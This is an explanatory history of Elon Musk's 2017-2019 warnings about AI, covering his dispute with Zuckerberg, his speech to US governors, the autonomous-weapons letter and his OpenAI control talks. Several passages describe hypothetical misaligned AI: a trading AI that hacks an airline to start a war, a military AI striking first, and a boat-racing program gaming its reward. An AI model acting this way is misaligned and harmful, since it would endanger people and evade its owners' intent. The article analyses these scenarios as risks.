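# Elon Musk's public warnings about artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2019

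## The Vanity Fair profile and the quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg

Elon Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. From 2017 to 2019, he was the best-known person warning that artificial intelligence could end human civilization. He was not an AI researcher, and others had made the case before him, but no one as famous had argued it as forcefully.

Musk warned about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or civilization falls into permanent ruin. The AI of the time was narrow, meaning it was built for one kind of task, such as driving a car or playing the board game Go. Musk worried mostly about what might come later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. Superintelligence, which Musk calls "digital superintelligence", would be far better than people at nearly all of them.

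By early 2017 Musk had been warning about AI for more than two years. In August 2014 he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Metz recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), an article for The New York Times. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That December he founded the AI laboratory OpenAI with Sam Altman and others.

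In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, with Musk among its sponsors. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists him on a nine-person panel about superintelligence with Bostrom and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind. According to Metz, one panelist after another said that superintelligence was possible, but Musk said no, and the audience laughed because they knew he thought it both possible and very dangerous. He later said in earnest, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending."

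### The early warnings

In October 2014, Musk described the danger in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco (Fortune, 2014). He spoke of a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it could improve itself, including its ability to make further improvements. Such a machine has a utility function, a quantity it tries to maximize, and Musk said the effect would be very bad if pursuing that quantity happened to be bad for humanity. His example was a spam filter that might decide to eliminate human beings, since they are the source of spam.

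*Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) quotes another version, which Musk told in a documentary by Werner Herzog. An AI instructed to maximize a hedge fund's portfolio could bet against consumer stocks, buy defence stocks and start a war. In both versions, the harm comes from the owner giving the machine the wrong goal, not from malice.

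A gap between the goal people write down and the goal they have in mind does occur in practice, though on a small scale. Metz describes how OpenAI trained a system to win points in a boat-racing video game, and the system won them by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. The other part of the argument, a machine that improves itself until nobody can stop it, had no such demonstration in 2017.

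The $10 million went to fairly ordinary technical and policy research, which is at odds with Musk's most famous line of 2014, that with AI "we're summoning the demon". The institute's announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), cited an open letter in which leading AI researchers asked for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. "I agree with them," Musk said. According to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the money supported 37 research projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. Another $1.5 million was for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, also contributed funds.

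### Dowd's profile, March 2017

Maureen Dowd's long profile in Vanity Fair brought Musk's fear of AI to a general readership. It presented him as so frightened that the fear shaped his other projects, including his plans for Mars. According to Newser's summary, *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), one of his reasons for wanting people on another planet was to have a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity.

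The Mars idea goes back to a conversation with Hassabis, which Musk's biographer Isaacson recounts in Readly's *The control key* (2023). Musk and Hassabis met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory. In the canteen, Musk explained that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk boasts accomplishments, slams critics at New York Times event*, Hassabis also thought Mars would be no help, because AI would travel with the colonists and destroy the colony too.

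Musk seems to have accepted the point. In the October 2014 interview where he talked about the spam filter, he said that Mars would probably not be a good place to escape to. The idea of Mars as a refuge in the 2017 profile is therefore hard to reconcile with his earlier view. If Isaacson has the order of events right, the profile also leaves out that a man building advanced AI helped give Musk the fear in the first place. Musk later invested in DeepMind, and told Dowd that he did it to keep a "wary eye" on the work, not to make money.

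Google, which Musk's old friend Larry Page co-founded, bought DeepMind in 2014. Dowd reported Musk's fear that Page could create "something evil by accident". Musk had already made the remark over dinner to Ashlee Vance, an earlier biographer. BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015) excerpted Vance's 2015 book. Musk thought Page was a decent man, but worried that because Page was nice himself, he assumed the machines would always do what people wanted.

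Page also expected computers to take over most jobs and thought people should welcome it, according to an interview he gave to the Financial Times, cited in Business Insider's *Elon Musk is terrified that Google CEO Larry Page will accidentally create 'evil' robots that take over the world*. Isaacson describes a heated argument between the two men at Musk's birthday party in 2013, which Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* retells. Musk said that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans entirely, and bristled at being called a "specist", a person biased towards his own species. Page's private remarks reach the public through Musk's biographers, so his side is probably underrepresented.

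Musk helped found OpenAI as an answer to Page. In its founding announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) described AI systems as impressive but narrow. It expected researchers to keep reducing their limits and thought AI might eventually reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task, though nobody could say when. Because it would then matter a great deal who was in the lead, OpenAI wanted there to be a leading laboratory that had no shareholders to please and could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI would be a nonprofit, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Musk and Altman, who later struggled over control of OpenAI, were co-chairs. The donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years.

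OpenAI was a laboratory set up to build the technology its founders were worried about, but some of the coverage misdescribed it. Fortune (2017), recommending Dowd's profile to its readers, called it an "ethics think tank", and Newser described it as a nonprofit for oversight.

One obvious objection to sharing advanced AI widely is that, if it is as dangerous as Musk said, careless and malicious people would get it too. OpenAI's founders had evidently thought of this. Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy of their announcement the same day, and in it they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The text on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely".

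The second objection is that another well-funded laboratory speeds up the race. Musk has more or less come to agree with his critics on this. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI to offset Google, and the later split that produced the rival laboratory Anthropic, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

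Dowd's profile included skeptics. Some called Musk a "drama queen", and some thought the whole campaign was meant to build his brand. Vance, his biographer, told her that Musk was sincere. "Elon is brutally logical," he said, and when Musk played the scenario through in his head, it ended badly for people. Neither side offered much evidence. Vance's impression carries some weight, but better evidence came out a year later from the other side of the argument.

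### Dinner in Palo Alto

On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Zuckerberg thought Musk was being an alarmist. He had also invited two top researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives, and the group tried to talk Musk out of his fears. Musk was not persuaded and told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

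Metz was the first to report the dinner, in June 2018. The quotation comes from Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory and was at the table; Zuckerberg and Musk would not discuss the evening in detail. LeCun was recalling a dinner from more than three years before, so the wording may not be exact, but he was there to argue against Musk and had no reason to flatter him. There was also no audience, and Musk could easily have nodded along. Together with his private arguments with Page and Vance, this makes the idea that his warnings were all brand-building look weak. Even if Musk was sincere, that does not show he was right.

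A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving project. The request left him open to a charge of hypocrisy. He could reply that driving is a narrow task, largely unrelated to the superintelligence he had warned about. That is partly fair, but the same small pool of researchers was working on both, and OpenAI's own announcement described human-level AI as something that might come from steadily removing the limits of narrow systems. If so, a company that hires top researchers to improve narrow AI also helps advance general AI.

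### The exchange of July 2017

The disagreement stayed mostly out of public view for more than two years, although Dowd's profile reported that Zuckerberg occasionally took swipes at Musk. It became a public row on Sunday 23 July 2017, when Zuckerberg answered questions live on Facebook while smoking meat in his back garden. Earlier that month, Musk had told a meeting of US governors that AI was the greatest risk civilization faced. Zuckerberg read aloud a question from a viewer who had seen an interview in which Musk named AI as his biggest fear, and who wanted to know what Zuckerberg thought (Clifford, 2017).

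Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic". He said he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible". Vanian observes that Zuckerberg did not single Musk out. That is true of the answer, but Zuckerberg had just read out a question that named Musk, so nobody watching can have doubted whom he meant.

The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) gives the fullest version of the rest of Zuckerberg's answer. He said AI would make cars safer than human drivers do and was already helping to diagnose illness and match patients with the right drugs. He found calls to slow it down "really questionable", because he thought arguing against AI meant arguing against cars that do not crash and better diagnosis for the sick. Axios (2017) reported that he expected large improvements in the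 quality of life within five to ten years. Lui's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (2017) includes his caution that people can use technology for good or bad, and have to be careful about what they build and how.

Musk replied on Twitter on the Tuesday: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He had 10.6 million followers at the time, according to Fortune (2017). Fortune also reported that a Twitter user had asked him for a well-written blog post with very strong arguments to win over sceptics. Musk wrote instead that a "movie on the subject" was coming soon.

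That evening Zuckerberg posted on Facebook about his hopes for AI in health care and self-driving cars, and mentioned that a paper from his company had won an award at a top computer vision conference. Vanian took the mention of the award as a hint to Musk that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. It may have been, but the post did not mention Musk, and the archive entry, *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award* (2017), presents it as congratulations to the research team. The award was also for computer vision, which is narrow AI, so it has little bearing on superintelligence.

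### What they disagreed about

Insults aside, Zuckerberg made the only real argument in the quarrel. He argued that AI will save lives on the road and in hospitals, so people will die if it is delayed. Those who raise the alarm about AI should therefore take into account the deaths that slowing it down would cause.

For narrow AI this is a good argument, but it depends on treating AI as a single thing that people are either for or against. A person can want self-driving cars soon and superintelligence much later, or never, and that was roughly Musk's position. Metz reports that on a Tesla earnings call in 2018, Musk scolded the news media for ignoring the deaths that autonomous driving could prevent, an argument Zuckerberg could also have made.

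Still, Zuckerberg's worry had some basis. Musk was calling for swift government regulation of AI, and a frightened legislature could easily write rules broad enough to restrict medical software too. Musk never addressed this in the exchange. He could have replied that society can recover from getting safer cars a few years late but not from extinction. Instead, he said that Zuckerberg did not understand the subject.

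Zuckerberg's argument had just as large a gap. To show that the doomsday talk was irresponsible, he needed some reason to think that superintelligence would not come, would be easy to control, or was too distant to worry about yet. He did not argue that it was too distant, although the World Economic Forum's article reported that AI leaders in 2017 generally thought machines were several decades from coming close to human-level intelligence, and that some doubted they ever would. Neither man gave a date or a probability, or suggested how a government might restrict dangerous AI while allowing useful AI.

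Many AI researchers sided with Zuckerberg. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told Wired that he and others had tried to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers, and that "apparently none of it has made a dent". In March 2018, at a private conference that Amazon organized in Palm Springs, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris that his fear of an AI arms race was "something you have made up". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, then told the audience that existing systems were too limited for it to make sense to spend much time on superintelligence. He added that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument".

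Etzioni was right about how limited the systems were, but he overstated his claim about who was worried. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, both sat on the Asilomar panel with Musk, and Selman told Metz that researchers were creating very powerful systems whose impact they could not understand. Experts' sense of the pace of progress was also unreliable. In January 2016 DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, which had beaten a professional Go player, a feat that even top researchers had thought was another decade off. Two weeks earlier, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

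Hassabis, who had warned Musk about AI in 2012 and was now building it for Google, told Metz in 2018 that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He thought the threat had not yet arrived, but that the field should use the quiet years "to prepare for when things get serious in the decades to come". Zuckerberg's position had shifted slightly by then. He told Congress that April that many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand", and that this would be a central question for the next decade and beyond.

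Zuckerberg later pursued superintelligence himself. In June 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs at Facebook's parent company, and in a public letter that July, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the technology was "now in sight" and would raise new safety concerns.

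## Two appeals to governments in the summer of 2017

Musk gave the warning that provoked Zuckerberg on Saturday 15 July 2017, on stage with Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, at the close of the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended the meeting, according to the association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. Musk and Sandoval spent most of the hour on cars, solar power and rockets. AI came up when Sandoval asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs.

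### Why regulation could not wait

Musk spoke briefly about jobs, saying that robots would do everything better than people and that he was not sure what to do about it. His main point, according to The Singju Post's transcript, was that "AI is a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had hurt some people but had never threatened society as a whole.

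He then argued that the usual way of making rules would fail for AI. Normally a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later a government sets up an agency while the companies complain. Society survives the accidents and learns from them, but after a catastrophe that ends civilization, there may be nobody left to learn. Musk therefore presented AI as a rare case that needed "proactive" regulation, with rules in place before the harm occurs.

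Musk next argued that a company whose rival is racing to build AI has to race too, or the rival will "crush" it. Its shareholders will also ask why it is not moving faster. Even if every company preferred that they all slow down, each would have good reason not to go first, and only somebody with authority over all of them could change that. Musk wanted regulators to make the companies pause, check that the technology was safe, and only then let them continue. Morris (2017) remarked the same day, in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, that these were strong words from someone occasionally linked with the anti-regulation wing of Silicon Valley.

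Musk had already tried to escape this pressure himself by founding OpenAI, which by his own later account made the race faster.

Musk's model for the regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety and also regulates SpaceX. He argued that even committed libertarians would not abolish it and trust manufacturers not to cut corners after a bad quarter. That is probably true, but the comparison also shows how hard the job would be. Aviation regulators know what to check largely because investigators have spent decades studying crashes. A regulator of superintelligence would have no such history to help it decide when it was safe to proceed, and Musk did not explain how it would decide.

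### Governor Ducey's objection

Two governors pressed Musk for specifics, CBS News reported in *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked what leaders should do about something so large. Musk told him to start by learning as much as possible about AI and how fast it was progressing.

Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona was harder to persuade. He had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, and was surprised that Musk wanted new ones before anybody knew exactly what they were dealing with. He said that if somebody came up with a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and there would be no natural gas. He asked what sort of rules Musk had in mind beyond "slow down".

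Musk replied that the government did not yet have even basic insight into AI. He said it should set up an ordinary regulatory agency to find out what the companies were doing and, once it understood the situation, write rules to protect the public. He expected most AI companies, though not his, to "squawk" that this would stifle innovation and drive the work to China. He did not believe them, because Boeing had not moved to China to escape regulators, and he thought AI companies would stay too unless the rules were really overbearing.

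This answers about half of Ducey's question. An agency that studies first and regulates later is much less likely to ban something as useful as natural gas by mistake, but Musk did not name any rule it might eventually make. The Boeing example is also weaker than it sounds, because Boeing needs the FAA's approval to sell aircraft to American airlines and would gain little by leaving. A laboratory abroad would not need anyone's approval to build a dangerous superintelligence, and by Musk's own account the damage would reach everyone.

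Musk recognized that regulation has drawbacks. Earlier in the talk, he had argued for clearing out old rules, as Rindels noted in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. He told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them, and recalled early laws that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every car.

Less than three weeks later, on a Tesla earnings call, Musk put his case more mildly. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks in full. He said that "insight is different from oversight", that government should at least have insight, and that he had never called for an end to AI development. He also complained of "straw man" versions of his views. He had a point, since he had not asked the governors for a ban. But he had told them that regulators should make companies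 pause until the technology was shown to be safe, which goes well beyond insight. The milder proposal is easier to defend, but an agency that could only observe AI development could not stop companies from rushing it to get ahead of each other.

Musk's request also did not quite suit his audience of state governors, because the American regulators he held up as models are federal. GeekWire described his proposal as something like a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration", which the governors had no power to create. Musk later complained that nobody had listened.

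### The AI that starts a war to make money

Musk told Hickenlooper that the greatest danger was "deep intelligence in the network" rather than a robot. He meant an AI that has no body and acts through computers. To show what harm it could do, he reused the share-trading story from Herzog's documentary and added a plot.

As before, the AI buys defence stocks and bets against consumer stocks, so it would profit from a war. To start one, it hacks into Malaysia Airlines' routing computer, sends an airliner over a war zone, and anonymously tips off the fighters that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk was referring to Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, but he stressed that he did not think an AI had caused the crash.

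GeekWire described a portfolio already heavy in defence stocks. In the transcript, the AI chooses those stocks itself, so its owner need not already hold shares that would profit from a war.

For the story to work, the AI has to pursue its goal literally, with nothing in its design that gives weight to the law or to the passengers' lives. OpenAI's boat-racing program makes this the best supported of the story's assumptions. The AI also has to break into a well-defended computer, write a believable tip, and predict, several moves ahead, how soldiers, governments and stock markets will react. No trading program of 2017 could do anything like this. A system that understood people this well would also understand that its owner did not want a war, but Musk argues that it would pursue its goal anyway.

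The AI would also need broad access. A program that could only send orders to a stock exchange could not reroute an aircraft, so this one would have to be able to reach the open internet, contact strangers and carry out a long plan unsupervised. The pilots and air traffic controllers would have to accept the strange route, and the men with the missile would have to believe the tip.

Musk could have used this example to answer Ducey. Without any theory of superintelligence, a regulator can ask what goal a company has given its system, which outside computers the system can reach, and whether a person approves its unusual actions. Musk never made that connection, and the example remained a frightening story. It also does not fully support his claim, because a war between Russia and its neighbours would be terrible but would not normally end civilization. That would take a nuclear war or an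 AI that nobody could switch off afterwards.

### What the researchers replied

AI researchers were mostly unimpressed. Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* quoted Subbarao Kambhampati, head of the field's main professional association, who thought that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, wrote that AI made a few existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created any new ones. The most useful replies came from five people whom the magazine Discover asked for comment for *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*.

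Several of them thought Musk was drawing attention away from more pressing problems. Oren Etzioni called his "obsession" a distraction from concerns about jobs and weapons. Raja Chatila, who chaired an AI ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, worried more about companies that put growth and shareholder value ahead of society, and wanted AI developers to be transparent and accountable. Martin Ford, who wrote a book on automation and unemployment, considered Musk's fears legitimate but thought mass job losses, cybercrime and autonomous military robots were more pressing.

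Etzioni, Ford and Walsh disagreed about regulation. Etzioni said that AI needed it "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Ford thought that immediate restrictions would make the United States lose its race with China. Musk had made a similar argument about competing companies, but he had no regulator to propose for competing countries. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called Musk's remarks "alarmist" but agreed that governments should start regulating at once. He wanted them to start with the "stupid AI" that already existed: biased algorithms, threats to privacy, the distortion of political debate, and weapons that make life-and-death decisions.

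Some of the critics agreed with Musk more than they seemed to. Etzioni said AI was a mere tool, but he also wanted research on "AI guardians", systems that would monitor other AI systems and help make sure they obeyed human laws and values. A mere tool would not need that kind of monitoring. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said that machines have no independent values and that "machine values are human values". She concluded that people from all walks of life should help develop the technology. Musk's trading AI fits her description, because its goal of making money is a human value. The trouble comes from all the other human values its owner left out.

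### How far away was it?

The critics' best argument was that the danger was decades away. Ford expected truly advanced AI to be at least 30 to 50 years away. Walsh said he had surveyed 300 leading researchers and that most expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. He concluded that the problem did not need immediate attention and expected safety researchers to have worked out the right safeguards by then.

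The survey gives Musk less support than he suggested. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) reported answers from 200 authors at two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, collected in January and February 2017. He asked them when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He put the same question to readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, and 548 of them took part.

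| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

These figures are medians, so the typical expert gave such a machine an even chance of existing within 44 to 48 years, a little sooner than "at least 50 more". More important, the typical expert also gave it a one-in-ten chance of existing within 16 to 18 years. That chance is too high to put the matter off, just as it would be if a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing by 2035.

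Etzioni had run his own survey in March 2016, which Walsh's paper describes. Of the 80 fellows of the main AI association who responded, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 67.5 per cent thought it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter answered "never". When Etzioni called the worry "very much a fringe argument" in 2018, he was right that few of his colleagues expected superintelligence soon, but three quarters of his respondents had expected it eventually.

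Machines that can do most human jobs had not arrived by December 2026, so none of the experts' later dates has been proved wrong. But forecasters now give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published the same month. Walsh thought in 2017 that public expectations might need to be "dampened", but Erdil's median is almost exactly the date that readers of The Conversation gave for even odds.

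Musk's own forecasts were no better where they can be checked. He gave the governors no date for superintelligence, but he predicted that within ten years almost all new cars would be autonomous and more than half of new American vehicles would be electric. In 20 years, he said, there would be no steering wheel, and driving would be like owning a horse. The ten years end in July 2027, but in late 2026 nearly all new cars still need a human driver, and electric cars make up well under half of American production. Musk was far too optimistic about the narrow AI that his own company was building, while many researchers now look too pessimistic about general AI. His error doesn't undermine his case for acting early, which never depended on a date, only on the possibility that dangerous AI arrives faster than governments can react.

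### The letter on autonomous weapons

Musk's next appeal was about weapons, which Etzioni, Walsh and Ford had all named among the nearer dangers. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack, and it needs only narrow AI. On 20 August 2017 Musk and other company founders published an open letter to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members also hold the talks on autonomous weapons. Walsh was a key organizer of the letter. He had called Musk alarmist a month before, but he had also listed killer robots among the things that governments should regulate immediately.

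According to the university's press release, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted as *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed the letter. They included Hassabis, his fellow DeepMind founder Mustafa Suleyman, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Thousands of researchers had signed a similar letter in 2015. In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Walsh said he now wanted to show that the industry shared the researchers' concerns and to push the UN to act faster.

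In December 2016 the treaty's members agreed to set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. The group was due to meet for the first time on 21 August 2017, but the UN cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Walsh was angry that the talks had stalled over "a few hundred thousand dollars".

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders warn that autonomous weapons threaten a "third revolution in warfare", with fighting on a larger scale than ever and too fast for humans to follow. They fear that despots and terrorists will turn the weapons on innocent people, and that hackers will take them over. They offer the diplomats technical advice and ask them to work hard at preventing an arms race, protecting civilians and avoiding instability. They implore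 governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

The letter does not contain the word "ban", but the press release began by announcing that the founders wanted the UN to ban the weapons, and most of the coverage repeated this. Morris (2017) used the word in the headline, *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, but then told readers that the letter itself was "more circumspect". Conn (2017) also reported a call for a ban, in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, on the Future of Life Institute's own website.

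The Cipher Brief, a national security website, was one of the few outlets to point out the difference. The 2015 signatories had asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thought the vaguer wording of 2017 was clearly intentional. According to The Cipher Brief, the most likely explanation is that the founders agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Militaries have used homing munitions since the Second World War, and many countries have automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles, but no agreed definition separated these from the weapons that worried the founders.

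Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, said in the press release that the world should ban lethal autonomous weapons. But he told IEEE Spectrum, speaking for himself, that he had not found any technical feature that both made a weapon fully autonomous and was easy for an outsider to verify. He preferred fail-safes and records that would identify the person who had authorized an attack. Walsh wanted a ban like those on chemical and biological weapons. Musk, who had also signed the 2015 letter, apparently wanted a ban too. The headlines therefore probably described Musk's own view correctly but misreported what he and the other founders had asked for.

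### From companies to countries

Musk extended the argument about competition to governments shortly after Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. On 4 September he wrote on Twitter that he thought competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI, rather than a national leader, might start the war if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win.

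This scenario resembles the one about the trading AI, except that the system pursues victory instead of profit and uses missiles instead of an airline's computer. It is more plausible in one respect, because a government might deliberately give a military system the weapons. It also exposes the gap in what he had told the governors, since a national regulator can slow every company in its country, but no regulator has authority over the countries themselves.

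The weapons talks have gone roughly as one would expect from this reasoning. On 21 November 2026, more than nine years after the letter, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

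Support for some kind of law has clearly grown. In 2017 only 19 countries were calling for an outright ban. A ban is a stronger demand than binding rules, however, so the two figures are not directly comparable. It is impossible to tell how much the founders' letter contributed. The weapons have also spread, and alarm is growing about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

The treaty works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. In November some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted binding law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials now think that governments should be ready to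 negotiate outside the treaty, as they did over land mines in the 1990s. That would get around the veto, but the new rules would bind only the countries that chose to join.

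## Leaving OpenAI's board

While Musk was asking governments to slow AI down, he was also negotiating, without the public's knowledge, to take charge of a company that would build it faster. On 20 February 2018, in a post welcoming new donors, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave its board but would "continue to donate and advise". OpenAI wrote that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, took this to refer to Tesla's work on self-driving cars.

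Most of the evidence about Musk's conflict with OpenAI comes from the lawsuit he brought against it in 2024. OpenAI, as a defendant, chose which emails to publish on its website, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* described one batch as meant to show the company's side of the story. Other emails come from court filings. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the two sets and marks which messages came from OpenAI's posts.

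### The cost of computing

The dispute began with the price of computers. On 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that a big cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but not larger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Engineers could now combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, he said, and a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to compete.

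In an email to Musk on 12 July, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and estimated that one Google team had around 100,000. He wrote that spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in all and that there could be a real chance of reaching it within about six to eight years. Musk received this forecast, which was too optimistic, three days before he spoke to the governors. Many outside researchers found his urgency absurd, but it matched what he was hearing from people at his own laboratory.

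Donations could not pay for this. OpenAI (2024) reported in its first release of emails, that March, that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had told Altman in November 2015, before the laboratory opened, that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. By the summer of 2017 he, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company.

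The private talks ran alongside the public warnings:

| Date in 2017 | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | | Musk tells Brockman that a nonprofit was right early on but may not be now |
| 15 July | Musk asks US governors for proactive regulation of AI | |
| 21 July | | Musk writes that China will try to obtain OpenAI's work, "maybe another reason to change course" |
| 25 July | Musk says Zuckerberg's understanding of AI is "limited" | |
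| 11 August | | OpenAI's program beats top players at the video game Dota, and Musk calls it "the triggering event" for the next step |
| 20 August | Musk and other founders publish the letter on autonomous weapons | |
| 28 August | | Musk says his co-founders should "go start a company" |
| 4 September | Musk warns that national competition over AI could start a world war | Brockman and Musk's go-between discuss his demand for 50 to 60 per cent of the shares |

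None of this makes the warnings insincere. OpenAI was caught in the race he had described to the governors, and a regulator with power over every laboratory would have slowed OpenAI too. But his listeners might have weighed his advice differently if they had known he was trying to become the majority owner of one of those laboratories.

### Who would control the company

Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, the go-between, sent him his co-founders' concerns on 28 August. Brockman and Sutskever could accept Musk having near-full control if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. But they wanted an ironclad guarantee that power would be spread after two or three years, so that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Zilis described this as the one non-negotiable point.

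Musk answered seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company." Something other than the guarantee may have annoyed him, since her list also covered his time, the division of shares and how much money to raise, and the talks resumed despite his reply.

On 13 September he proposed a board in an email that OpenAI (2024) included in its second release that December. He would get four seats for his investment, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited was against them.

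The voting rule in the same email undercuts that promise, because all but one of the existing directors had to approve any new one. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every new director and kept their four-to-three majority indefinitely. The rule would also have stopped Musk from packing the board with allies.

Two days later, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, as the planned home for OpenAI. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they still wanted to work with Musk, but that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, yet he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job.

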